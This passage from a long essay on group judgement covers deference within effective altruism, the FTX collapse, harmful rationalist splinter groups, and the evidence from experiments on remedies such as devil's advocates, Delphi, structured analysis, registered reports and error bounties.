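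Both posts accept deferring but ask people to say when they are doing it, so that a critic can answer the person who originated a view instead of a vague consensus. *Deferring* also argues that it is better for a community to rely together on one named source, such as an expert report, than on long chains of private trust. The members' errors would still have a common cause, but everyone would know they were relying on only one opinion.

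*Deferring* also recommends, more surprisingly, that effective altruists be more willing to follow instructions they disagree with. The post argues that a movement whose leaders are reluctant to give orders will coordinate by pressing people to share the same beliefs, which does more harm. Following instructions despite disagreement could work if people can keep their actions separate from their beliefs. The dissonance experiments, in which writing an essay shifted students' opinions, give some reason to doubt that they can.

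### Do members defer too much?

Joey (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, argued that members often defer on major questions they should investigate themselves, and that people should defer less as they gain experience. He describes two donors. John, who has read one book about effective altruism, gives a tenth of his income to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities full-time. Joey thinks that is the right choice for John. Sally has worked in the movement for years and knows of promising projects that most members haven't heard of. She spends dozens of hours investigating, but still gives her money to the movement's main funds because their staff have more experience.

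Joey thinks this is a loss. Like the second diner in Banerjee's example, Sally may be making a sensible bet for herself, but nobody else benefits from what she knows.

Several people disagreed in the comments. One doubted that effective altruists defer more than law students or other groups he had belonged to, and suggested they are just more likely to admit it. Another answered that they defer a lot compared with the standard they set themselves. Stefan Schubert thought many effective altruists defer too little, because people naturally give their own beliefs too much weight. Asked for examples, he said he couldn't prove that any particular person had deferred too little, because that depends on which view is right. Researchers could measure over-copying in the urn experiments because they knew which urn they had picked, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about which cause deserves the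 most money.

*Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 forum users said whom they deferred to most about when advanced AI would arrive. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the movement's work. Each was at least twice as common as any of the rest. Four other people formed a middle group, and the remaining votes were spread more thinly.

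The survey's organisers thought that Cotra and two of the four relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so someone who trusts all three has less support than three independent sources would give. The respondents were volunteers, and had to decide for themselves how much study makes a view one's own. One commenter pointed out that people may also claim to have their own view because it sounds impressive. Another suspected that some of the people named less often were themselves deferring to those named more often, which the survey could not detect. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* proposes that people say whom they are deferring to when they quote a date, or admit that they don't know whom to trust.

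### When to trust one's own side

*Ingroup Deference* starts from the view that a member who has to trust someone's judgment should usually give equal weight to fellow members and equally able outsiders, because movements that do otherwise tend to become echo chambers.

Outsiders' disbelief is informative even if, as members sometimes answer, those outsiders haven't studied the arguments. The scholars of any religion usually know the arguments for it best, but it is still informative that most other people find it too implausible to look into. The post relies on a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same beliefs and reason perfectly, and this is common knowledge between them. Then they cannot knowingly disagree about how likely something is, even if one has far more information, because each would treat the other's opinion as evidence.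 So better information on one side can't fully explain a disagreement that persists. The two sides must also have started from different assumptions or doubt each other's reasoning.

A member may, however, know how her group came to believe something. The post shows why this matters with a small model. Half of a population are sceptics, who initially think a claim is 33 percent likely, and half are enthusiasts, who start at 50 percent. Anna investigates the claim. She has a 10 percent chance of finding evidence that justifies raising her confidence by 17 points, a 10 percent chance of finding evidence that justifies lowering it by 17, and an 80 percent chance of finding nothing useful. She then announces that the claim is 50 percent likely.

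She could be a sceptic who found supporting evidence or an enthusiast who found nothing, and the second is eight times as likely. What other people should conclude depends on whether they know which she is:

| What the listener knows about Anna | If the listener is a sceptic | If the listener is an enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Only her announcement | 35% | 52% |
| She was a sceptic and found evidence | 50% | 67% |
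| She was an enthusiast and found nothing | 33% | 50% |

A listener in the middle row can reasonably be more confident than the public, even if she doesn't know whether sceptics or enthusiasts start from the better assumption. A listener in the bottom row should ignore Anna's announcement.

The post applies this to three beliefs that are unusually common among effective altruists. It gives members' views on whether AI could wipe out humanity only slightly more weight than other people's. Many members were worried before anyone had done much research, and newcomers who found the idea implausible were more likely to leave (selective exit). It gives members' views considerably more weight on whether AI could make the economy grow explosively, because more of them began with ordinary views and changed their minds after studying the question. It gives members' views less weight than outsiders'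 on whether polyamory works well, because the movement attracts people who are open to unusual relationships and who, according to the post, show no sign of having studied the matter more carefully than anyone else.

This is a sensible rule, but it depends on members accurately remembering how they came to their beliefs. A convert may sincerely recall being persuaded by the arguments when she was in fact persuaded by her friends. The post suggests a useful check. If the movement's research on economic growth is public and important, investors have a strong motive to read it, so a member who thinks she knows better than they do should be able to explain why they haven't read it.

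One commenter thought members also deserve credit for having been right before. The reply was that outsiders can see the same record, so members would have to explain why they judge it better. There is also no agreed record to judge. Members point to having taken Covid and AI progress seriously early on, and critics point to FTX, but both are picking examples after the event. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in risks such as AI expected faster AI progress than experienced general forecasters did, and the specialists have been closer to the truth so far. Some of them belonged to the movement, but the tournament didn't measure how accurate its members are as a group. A fair test would need a list of dated predictions that someone compiled before knowing how they turned out.

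### Criticism from a philosopher

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the movement's research practices for years on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*. He has some ties to the movement himself. The Bio(un)ethical podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk* introduces him as a professor at Vanderbilt University and an affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre with close links to effective altruism.

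Thorstad thinks members rely too heavily on a few celebrated figures. Members are more likely to read and believe these people, and may end up citing their opinions as if they were evidence. He also argues that the movement's funding steers researchers towards the topics and conclusions its funders favour, even if nobody intends this.

Thorstad's most detailed complaint is about peer review. Before an academic journal publishes a paper, specialists usually comment on it anonymously, and the editors can reject it or demand changes. Much of the movement's influential work appears instead on blogs and forums or in foundation reports. Forum comments arrive after publication, from whoever is interested. When a foundation seeks reviews, it pays the reviewers, tells the authors who the reviewers are, and almost always publishes the report whatever the reviews say. According to Thorstad, Open Philanthropy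 commissioned academic reviews of some of its best-known reports, but some of the reviews were unenthusiastic and the foundation didn't always act on them.

*Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* defends the movement's thinkers. Its author, a blogger, once wondered whether members had adopted the movement's main ideas because they were catchy. He became more confident after taking a job at Forethought, a research organisation within the movement, and getting to know its leading figures. He reports that "more than a decade of full-time work" went into the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, and that many clever people examined the arguments before the public saw them.

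This is one employee's impression of people he admires, but he has seen more of how they work than most critics have. It is fairly good evidence against the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't resolve Thorstad's complaint about independence, because people who share an assumption can check an argument for ten years without questioning it. A study like Greenberg's could show how serious the problem is by tracing the movement's main claims back through citations and counting the separate pieces of evidence they rest on.

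Thorstad's case for journals also has weaknesses. He cites studies in which papers and grant proposals that reviewers rated highly later received more citations, but citations are a poor guide to truth, and many experiments from leading journals have failed to replicate. His own experience suggests that journals may not publish the criticism he wants. He says they reject his papers criticising effective altruism most often because reviewers or editors think the ideas he criticises are too weak to deserve a reply. One editor worried that publishing a rebuttal would make those ideas look respectable.

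This partly supports members' complaint that journals have little room for strange new subjects. It also leaves the movement with few expert critics, because many of the academics who disagree with it most strongly don't think it is worth arguing with. Members then hear mostly from one another, although they haven't shut anyone out.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the effective altruism movement's biggest donors. It collapsed within days in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Many people inside and outside the movement took this as proof that its members have poor judgment.

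Before the collapse, ordinary members could see that much of the movement's new money came from Bankman-Fried's young company in a volatile industry. He hid his misuse of customers' deposits, and professional investors with far more at stake also missed it. In March 2023, however, *Time* magazine reported that people who had worked with him had warned several of the movement's leaders about his honesty as early as 2018. The complaints concerned an earlier company and did not show that he would commit this fraud, but they were a reason to be careful about praising him in public.

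In a June 2022 comment, Joey defended people who ignore the advice of established organisations. One of his examples was FTX, which he said experienced people had recommended against and which now seemed extremely valuable. When FTX collapsed five months later, someone could have used the same facts to argue that members should defer more. Neither argument is strong, because the advisers had presumably doubted that the company was a good idea rather than foreseen a fraud, and one case is little evidence of how often such advice is right.

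The fairest criticism is that charities and the movement's leaders took too few precautions. Cryptocurrency companies often fail without any fraud, so charities could have planned for losing the money, and leaders could have tied the movement's reputation less closely to one donor, without suspecting him of anything.

### What the surveys measured

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports the answers that 1,312 people gave in December 2022 to questions about the collapse of FTX. Their satisfaction with the community was about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being before the collapse. In the survey, 58 percent said the collapse had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations and 55 percent about the community and its norms, but only 25 percent had new concerns about the movement's principles. Almost a third had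 lost substantial trust in its leaders or public figures.

A donor's fraud is weak evidence against the idea of giving effectively, so members may have been right to blame the institutions more than the principles. But people protecting their central beliefs would probably have given the same answers.

A year later, 398 people answered a follow-up, Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results*. Average satisfaction had fallen further, from 6.99 to 6.77. Forty-one percent agreed that the movement lacked leadership, while 22 percent disagreed. Some respondents gave groupthink, overconfidence or too much deference as reasons for dissatisfaction, but these were not among the five reasons people most often rated as very important. Complaints about the movement's cause priorities, leaders, diversity, scandals and focus on AI were more common.

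The researchers matched some respondents with their own earlier answers. Satisfaction in this group had fallen by 0.41 points, compared with 0.22 for the whole sample. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the two falls really differ. If they do, the reason could be selective exit, meaning that some of the unhappiest people had left, but the matched respondents were also more satisfied than the others to begin with.

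The matched respondents also remembered being less satisfied just after the collapse (6.9) than they had reported at the time (7.4). Rethink Priorities suggests they may have been thinking of a slightly later period, when they had learned more about the fraud. If they instead misremembered, that would be a problem for anyone following the advice in *Ingroup Deference*, because it may be even harder to remember why one came to believe something than how one felt a year ago.

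Members disagree, at least about where the money should go. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that in 2024, over a third of respondents put climate change at or near the top of their priorities, while a similar share thought it should get little or no funding. The movement is also growing again. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs many of its events, reports growth of 20 to 25 percent in a year, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024. But growth doesn't show whether a group corrects its errors, and it brings in more people like John, who have good reason to defer.

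### Small groups that went badly wrong

The most serious failures happened in small groups near the rationalist community. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) describes three of these groups, drawing on interviews with ten people linked to such groups. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival with a domineering leader. Leverage Research was a psychology research organisation where some staff came to believe that demons were interfering with their minds. The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists, have been linked to six violent deaths.

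Most of the interviewees blamed the groups' beliefs more than sleep deprivation or threats. In Brennan's account, the Zizians had argued for years that people should always escalate when threatened, and then they did so. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously and are willing to break with convention. This can turn out well, but it makes mistakes more harmful, especially when people act on someone else's ideas. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, said of rationalists, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

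Isolation then removed people who might have objected. When a member of Black Lotus criticised its leader, the leader would ask several followers what they thought and send one who agreed with him to talk to the critic. Suppose he asked four people, who each independently sided with him a quarter of the time. At least one would agree with him in 68 percent of disputes, so the critic would usually hear that the leader was right, even though most followers thought he was wrong.

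Leverage's isolation seems to have been unplanned. Staff lived together to save money, and dated and socialised mostly within the organisation. Its research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier groups couldn't see what was going wrong in the others. Other rationalists unintentionally made the isolation worse. Leverage had a bad reputation, and its staff grew tired of defending it at parties and stopped going. Outsiders who treat members of a worrying group with suspicion may therefore help isolate them.

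Brennan found that groups did better when they had to accomplish something outside the group. People at Leverage who worked on a cryptocurrency fared better than those who spent ten hours at a time analysing each other's minds. This fits the example of the commune that farms by its doctrine, since a program that won't run is as hard to explain away as a failed harvest. But the difference may also be because steadier people chose the practical projects. Another interviewee noticed that people in the same group could have very different experiences, depending partly on whether they felt secure enough to object or leave. Hirschman worried that exit weakens voice, but someone with nowhere else to live may not dare to complain at all.

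There is little evidence here, and Brennan is open about its limits. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and a family friend. The Zizians have no former members to interview, so the account of them is partly guesswork. One interviewee suspected that rationalists produce no more abusive groups than anyone else, and that theirs just make better stories. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, several of which seem to have done no harm. To find out whether that is unusual, someone would have to count such groups in similarly sized communities around churches, yoga studios or start-ups, including those no journalist has heard of.

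## Tests of remedies

Many remedies have been proposed for poor group judgement, from appointing an official critic to paying strangers to look for mistakes. Researchers have tested some of these in randomised experiments, where chance decides who gets the remedy. For others, they have only compared people who used the remedy with people who didn't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. A few remedies are supported only by arguments or examples.

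| Remedy | What it is meant to repair | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Voicing doubts | Randomised experiments |
| Private estimates, Delphi | Voicing doubts | Randomised experiments |
| Structured techniques for analysts | Noticing mistakes | Randomised experiments |
| Prizes for criticism | Noticing and voicing | Examples |
| Trial registration | Hearing unwelcome results | Before-and-after comparison |
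| Registered reports | Hearing unwelcome results | Comparison without random assignment |
| Adversarial collaboration | Hearing the other side | Individual cases |
| Betting on replications | Hearing doubts | Forecasts checked against results |
| Paid error-hunting | Noticing and acting | Counts of errors found |

A remedy with good evidence isn't necessarily a good remedy, since a careful experiment can also show that something fails.

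### Appointed critics and sincere ones

A devil's advocate is supposed to let a group hear objections without anyone risking a friendship or a career. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, suspected that people respond differently to a critic who is playing a part than to one who believes the objections.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes two experiments. In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The experimenters had written all the messages that participants saw. In some groups everyone agreed, and in others one person argued for a much larger sum. This person's arguments were always the same, but some participants thought the person meant them, while others knew that the experimenter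 had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of the view they already held. Facing a devil's advocate seems to have helped them convince themselves.

The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then suggested solutions. In one version, everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed what she had been asked to argue. Even so, only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions.

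This result is strange because the participants knew that the appointed critic agreed with her own arguments, so they had as much reason to take her seriously as they did the sincere dissenter. An appointed critic's objections are usually weak evidence because she would object anyway, as with Israel's devil's advocate unit. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a role, partly because they can't hope to change her mind. But both experiments counted thoughts or ideas, and neither problem had a right answer, so they couldn't show whether people's judgment improved.

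Other research is more favourable to the devil's advocate. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the available experiments and found that people made better decisions when given an expert's plan with a critique than when given the plan alone. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, covers 52 studies from 50 years and also finds that the experiments favour devil's advocacy. Case and field studies favour dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also argue for a rival plan. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but most of their participants were students, and the experiments did not include leaders, who were clearly involved in the field studies.

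These findings are compatible with Nemeth's if a scripted critic is better than none and a sincere one is better still. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested both kinds of dissent in one experiment with 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. In some groups all the members preferred the same option, while in others they disagreed, and some groups were asked to use a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option, apparently in part because it affected how confident they were.

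*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) used a similar design to study why groups keep putting money into a failing course of action. Groups did this less when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate may have made it easier for members with real doubts to voice them. If so, the role would be least useful in a group whose doubters have already left.

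A group can easily appoint a critic, but to have sincere dissenters it must recruit them or avoid driving them away. In Schlitz's interview with Nemeth, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90 percent of the time, but that one challenger, even a mistaken one, can free others to think for themselves. She also describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff spend several days writing a case against each investment they have just decided to make and then answer questions about it. She thinks this comes close to real dissent. When Schlitz asked how it had affected the firm's performance, Nemeth described the process but gave no results.

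The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against proposed saints and dropped the traditional role in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited criticism from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. Spirituality & Health reports that the Church listened to him and decided that his argument was irrelevant. A group that invites a sincere critic hears the objection but still decides how much it matters.

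*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an attempt to use a language model to argue against a group's majority, so that a member with little power doesn't have to be the first to object. A program has no career to lose by objecting, but if people discount a human critic because she is playing a role, they may discount a program for the same reason.

### Estimating in private before talking

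Asking people for their views before they hear anyone else's keeps them from copying one another. The Delphi method does this with anonymous questionnaires. Each person gives an estimate and may add a comment, an organiser sends everyone a summary, and they all estimate again. The result is usually the median of the last round's estimates. In the nominal group technique, people also estimate privately, but then discuss the question face to face before giving a final private estimate.

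In early experiments with Delphi, how far people moved in the second round depended on both their distance from the group's median and their distance from the truth. Moving towards the median doesn't by itself make the median more accurate. Suppose five people estimate 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70, and the right answer is 35. If everyone moves halfway to the median of 50, their estimates become 35, 40, 50, 55 and 60, and the median is still 50. For it to improve, someone has to move for another reason. If the person who said 50 reads a good comment and changes to 40, the median also falls to 40. A version of Delphi that reports only the median therefore leaves out much of what could make the second round more accurate than the first.

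Rowe and Wright's review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi was more accurate than an average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. These counts show which method was usually more accurate, but not by how much.

A later experiment found a smaller advantage. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each method, and asked each group to estimate ten percentages. Overall, the methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi groups did better than ordinary meetings on two questions and about as well on the other eight. Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts whose value depends on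 the right answer, did worse than meetings on three questions and better on none.

Graefe and Armstrong had expected all three structured methods to beat meetings, as had the eight experts they consulted, most of whom had experience with prediction markets. But with 11 groups per method, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. The students also had no boss in the room, so they were under little pressure that anonymity could remove. And because the researchers chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge, the experiment doesn't show whether Delphi helps with hidden profiles.

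Delphi did better than a simple average of participants' initial answers, while nominal groups and markets improved little on that average. The average is easy to calculate, so a committee that isn't prepared to run Delphi can get much of the benefit by collecting everyone's written answers before the chairwoman speaks and averaging them.

The participants preferred methods that involved talking: they rated meetings and nominal groups as cooperative and effective, and prediction markets as the most difficult and least satisfying. A community whose members meet partly for company may drop an accurate method because they don't enjoy it.

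Using private estimates doesn't require people to stop influencing one another permanently. In *The Science of Making Groups Smarter*, an October 2026 interview with the Annenberg School for Communication about his book *Goodthink*, Damon Centola argues that social influence helps or harms a group depending on the structure of its network. The Delphi method fits that view, since everyone sees the same summary and no member is at the centre of the network. It doesn't limit communication in the way the Zollman effect might suggest.

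### A matrix for intelligence analysts

After the September 2001 attacks and the mistakes about Iraq's weapons, a 2004 law required American intelligence agencies to use structured techniques meant to reduce bias. In one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), an analyst lists possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Filling in every cell is meant to stop her from collecting support for the explanation she likes.

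In the main test, Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or their own approach on a problem with a known answer (*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, 2019). The analysts trained in ACH didn't follow all the steps. The evidence that ACH reduced bias was mixed, and ACH may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. The trained analysts were less likely to use information about how common each possibility was to begin with.

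Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) encourages analysts to ignore base rates. Suppose an analyst sees a tanker truck near a depot. In the analyst's experience, 95 percent of such trucks carry fuel and 5 percent carry chemical weapons. This truck has an unusual guard, which is four times as likely if the truck carries weapons as if it carries fuel. In the ACH table, the guard counts against fuel and nothing counts against weapons, so weapons ranks first. But the guard only changes the odds of weapons to fuel from 5:95 to 20:95, so the truck has an 83 percent chance of carrying fuel.

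In another experiment, people playing the part of analysts gave probabilities before and after using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Individually, they were as accurate as a control group, and their averaged judgements were more accurate before they used ACH. For the 50 analysts, adjusting each one's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts was much simpler than ACH and worked better, reducing the average error by 61 percent.

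RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that, in a small sample of intelligence publications, the minority that used structured techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. But the analysts had chosen whether to use the techniques, and more thorough analysts may have been more likely to do so. RAND called for controlled experiments.

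A technique can do harm if it makes people more confident but not more accurate. According to Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, a 2025 experiment by Otzipka found that people who used ACH to judge a suspect's guilt became significantly more confident without becoming more accurate or less biased. This is a brief second-hand account, but the danger is plausible because a completed ACH table looks like evidence that someone has checked the conclusion.

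### Prizes for criticism

In 2022 effective altruists held a public contest for criticism of their movement. It attracted 341 entries, and the judges divided $120,000 among 31 of them. GiveWell ran a separate contest that year for arguments that could change how it spends its money.

A prize for criticism gives outsiders a reason to study a group they would otherwise ignore. It also makes criticism look invited, which should make speaking up less risky for members. But nobody has compared groups that offer prizes with similar groups that don't, so the case for prizes rests on argument and a few examples.

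The number of decisions that a criticism contest changes would be a better measure of its success than the number of entries, since large prizes can attract entries regardless of merit. Members of the community also usually choose the winners, and they tend to be more impressed by criticism that shares most of their assumptions. GiveWell's staff can much more easily assess and reward an argument that they misjudged one charity's costs than an argument that their whole approach is mistaken. A contest could therefore correct a community's errors of detail while leaving its central beliefs untouched, and members might reasonably but wrongly conclude that those beliefs had passed a severe test.

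### Choosing the question before seeing the answer

A researcher whose drug fails to prevent heart attacks may notice that patients who took it had fewer strokes or lower blood pressure. If she measures ten unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking significant by luck, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will. She can then present that one as the study's main outcome. Trial registration prevents this by making researchers announce their main outcome in advance. A 1997 US law led to a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov.

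Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all of them funded by one American government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered in advance, and all 25 of the later ones had:

| Result on the main outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
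|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

Of the 25 later trials, two succeeded on their main outcome and 12 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. One or both of the two may also be among the 12. If researchers had been free to choose the outcome after the trial, 12 to 14 trials (48 to 56 percent) could therefore have reported a success, almost the same share as before 2000.

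Registration began for every trial at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the figures. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternatives. For instance, the later trials were no less likely to compare the drug with a placebo, and nearly all of them tested treatments that had already shown promise. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so new treatments had less to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change.

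A journal can still reject a registered study because its result is disappointing. Registered reports address this by having reviewers approve the question and method in advance. The journal then promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan, so reviewers who dislike the results can no longer block publication by faulting the method they approved.

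*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers chosen at random. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports.

A 96 percent rate of positive results in ordinary papers is hard to believe. Suppose a typical experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which is generous for psychology. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80 percent of the results would be positive. Many failures must therefore be missing from these papers, or researchers must have turned some into successes. A rate of 44 percent is about what one would expect if half the hypotheses were true.

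However, researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt. More than half of the registered reports were replications, often of findings that people already doubted. But among those that tested a new idea, only half found support for it, so replications can't explain most of the gap. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, set out to compare registered reports more fairly by matching them closely with ordinary ones, and noted that there was still relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended.

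Registering a study's plan in advance seems to achieve less when nobody checks the plan. One comparison found positive results in 64 percent of registered psychology papers, against 79 percent of unregistered ones. Another matched 193 registered studies with 193 similar unregistered studies and found no such difference, although the registered studies usually had larger samples. Researchers can write a plan too vague to constrain them, or depart from their plan without saying so, and a reader who sees only that a plan exists will trust the result too much.

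The *European Journal of Parapsychology*, many of whose contributors believed in psychic powers, was one of the earliest journals to use something like registered reports. From 1976, it allowed researchers to have a study accepted before they ran it. Over 17 years, significant results were less common in these studies than in the others. This evidence is only circumstantial, because nobody assigned studies to the two groups at random. But the journal's policy shows that people can adopt a strict test of a belief they hold, perhaps because they expect to pass it and want to persuade sceptics who would dismiss anything less.

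### Rivals who design a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree plan a study together and agree beforehand what each side expects. This makes it harder for either side to dismiss the method once the results come in, and it gives each side's evidence a better hearing than Jill gave Ian's.

Daniel Kahneman reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at around $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. The two researchers worked together on Killingsworth's data, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator, and concluded in 2023 that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest 15 to 20 percent of people. Each had been partly right, which probably made it easier for them to agree.

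A much larger collaboration tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a certain kind of connectedness, which the theory's supporters expect to find mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories helped define the predictions, and laboratories committed to neither ran the experiments.

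The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in April 2025. The researchers showed 256 people pictures for different lengths of time while recording their brain activity in three ways. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared, but the researchers mostly didn't find the second burst. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but they didn't. Some other predictions of each theory succeeded.

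Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters could argue that the failed predictions were not central, or that the instruments were too crude to detect what they expected. The dispute got worse in one way after the first results came out in 2023, when 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. After about seven years of work, the collaboration had produced evidence from tests that both sides helped design, but they still disagreed about what the evidence meant. Everyone else gained more than the theorists did, because a student choosing between the theories now knows which predictions failed.

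People who volunteer to work with their opponents may already be unusually open-minded, so these cases can't show what would happen if a funder required others to do the same.

### Bets and bounties

Researchers bet on a replication by trading contracts that pay, for example, a dollar if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. Someone who thinks the chance of success is only 20 percent will sell that contract for 50 cents, and such sales push the price down. Everyone can then see from the price how much doubt there is, but not who has it, so a junior researcher can bet against her professor's famous result and make money if she is right.

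Across 103 replications in several large projects, market prices correctly predicted the outcome 73 percent of the time, with 50 percent as the cutoff. Averaging estimates from the same sort of researchers did nearly as well, at 71 percent. Election markets show a similar pattern. Graefe and Armstrong cite research in which the Iowa Electronic Markets came closer to the result than individual polls 74 percent of the time, but the advantage disappeared once researchers averaged the polls and adjusted them for their tendency to exaggerate leads. Most of the benefit of betting seems to come from asking people and combining their answers, which is cheaper.

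Bets on whether a study will replicate can't be settled until somebody runs the replication, and no market can settle a bet on a doctrine that makes no checkable prediction. Even when traders expect a replication to fail, nobody has to act on the price, and researchers went on citing the papers that failed to replicate.

Software companies have long paid outsiders to find security flaws, and some scientists now do something similar. In 2024 a project called ERROR, based at the University of Bern, began paying reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check an influential paper's data and code, with a bonus of up to 2,500 francs for finding serious mistakes. The paper's authors also receive a small payment for cooperating, and another if the reviewer finds no important errors. These payments reward checking that most scientists do unpaid, if at all, and make an error report look less like a personal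 attack.

Abel Brodeur and many colleagues rechecked 110 recent papers from leading economics and political science journals and reported in 2024 that about a quarter contained nontrivial coding errors. About 72 percent of the significant results stayed significant under reasonable alternative analyses. But these journals required authors to share their data, so authors knew that someone might check their work. ERROR has a more serious selection problem because it needs authors' consent, and those who suspect an error in their paper have the most reason to refuse. No one has yet shown that paying people to find errors makes later papers more accurate.

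### Remedies for a group that is sure it is right

A group that feels certain has little reason to pay for a standing critic, because it expects the critic to find nothing. But the same certainty makes some other remedies look cheap. Suppose a group is 99 percent sure of its doctrine and considers offering $100,000 to anyone who can refute it. The group expects the offer to cost $1,000 on average. If the doctrine in fact has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and a critic could show it when it is, the true average cost is $30,000. The more overconfident the members are, the better the offer looks to them. Bets, registered plans and adversarial collaborations appeal to such groups for the same reason, as the parapsychologists' journal suggests.

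A group has to agree beforehand what would count as a refutation and let someone outside the group judge whether it has occurred. Leland Jensen predicted a nuclear war to the minute, but this precision did little to correct his sect's method of prediction, because he and Neal Chase also decided what each failure meant.

Other remedies survive in a confident group because they don't disturb anyone. A devil's advocate can speak for ten minutes without affecting the decision, an analyst can fill in her table after making up her mind, and a researcher can register a plan that rules nothing out. One way to tell whether a remedy has become a ritual is to count how often it changes a decision. Suppose one plan in ten needs changing, and a critic who is good at spotting such plans has reviewed 40 of them. If the group takes her seriously, the chance that it changed none of the 40 is only about 1.5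 percent. Most groups with that record will assume their plans are exceptionally good, but they may instead be ignoring the critic.

Counting is also easy to game, because members who know about it can accept a few harmless objections to improve their record. A more informative test would be to give the critic some plans with a known flaw and see whether the group fixes it, much as airports test their guards by sending through a fake weapon.

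A law created a register of trials, and leading journals began to refuse trials that weren't on it, so heart researchers registered theirs without first having to be persuaded that their own judgement was unreliable. Outsiders could impose registration because they controlled something the researchers needed. A church or a campaign group doesn't depend on journals in this way, but a large donor who isn't a member could make similar demands before giving money.
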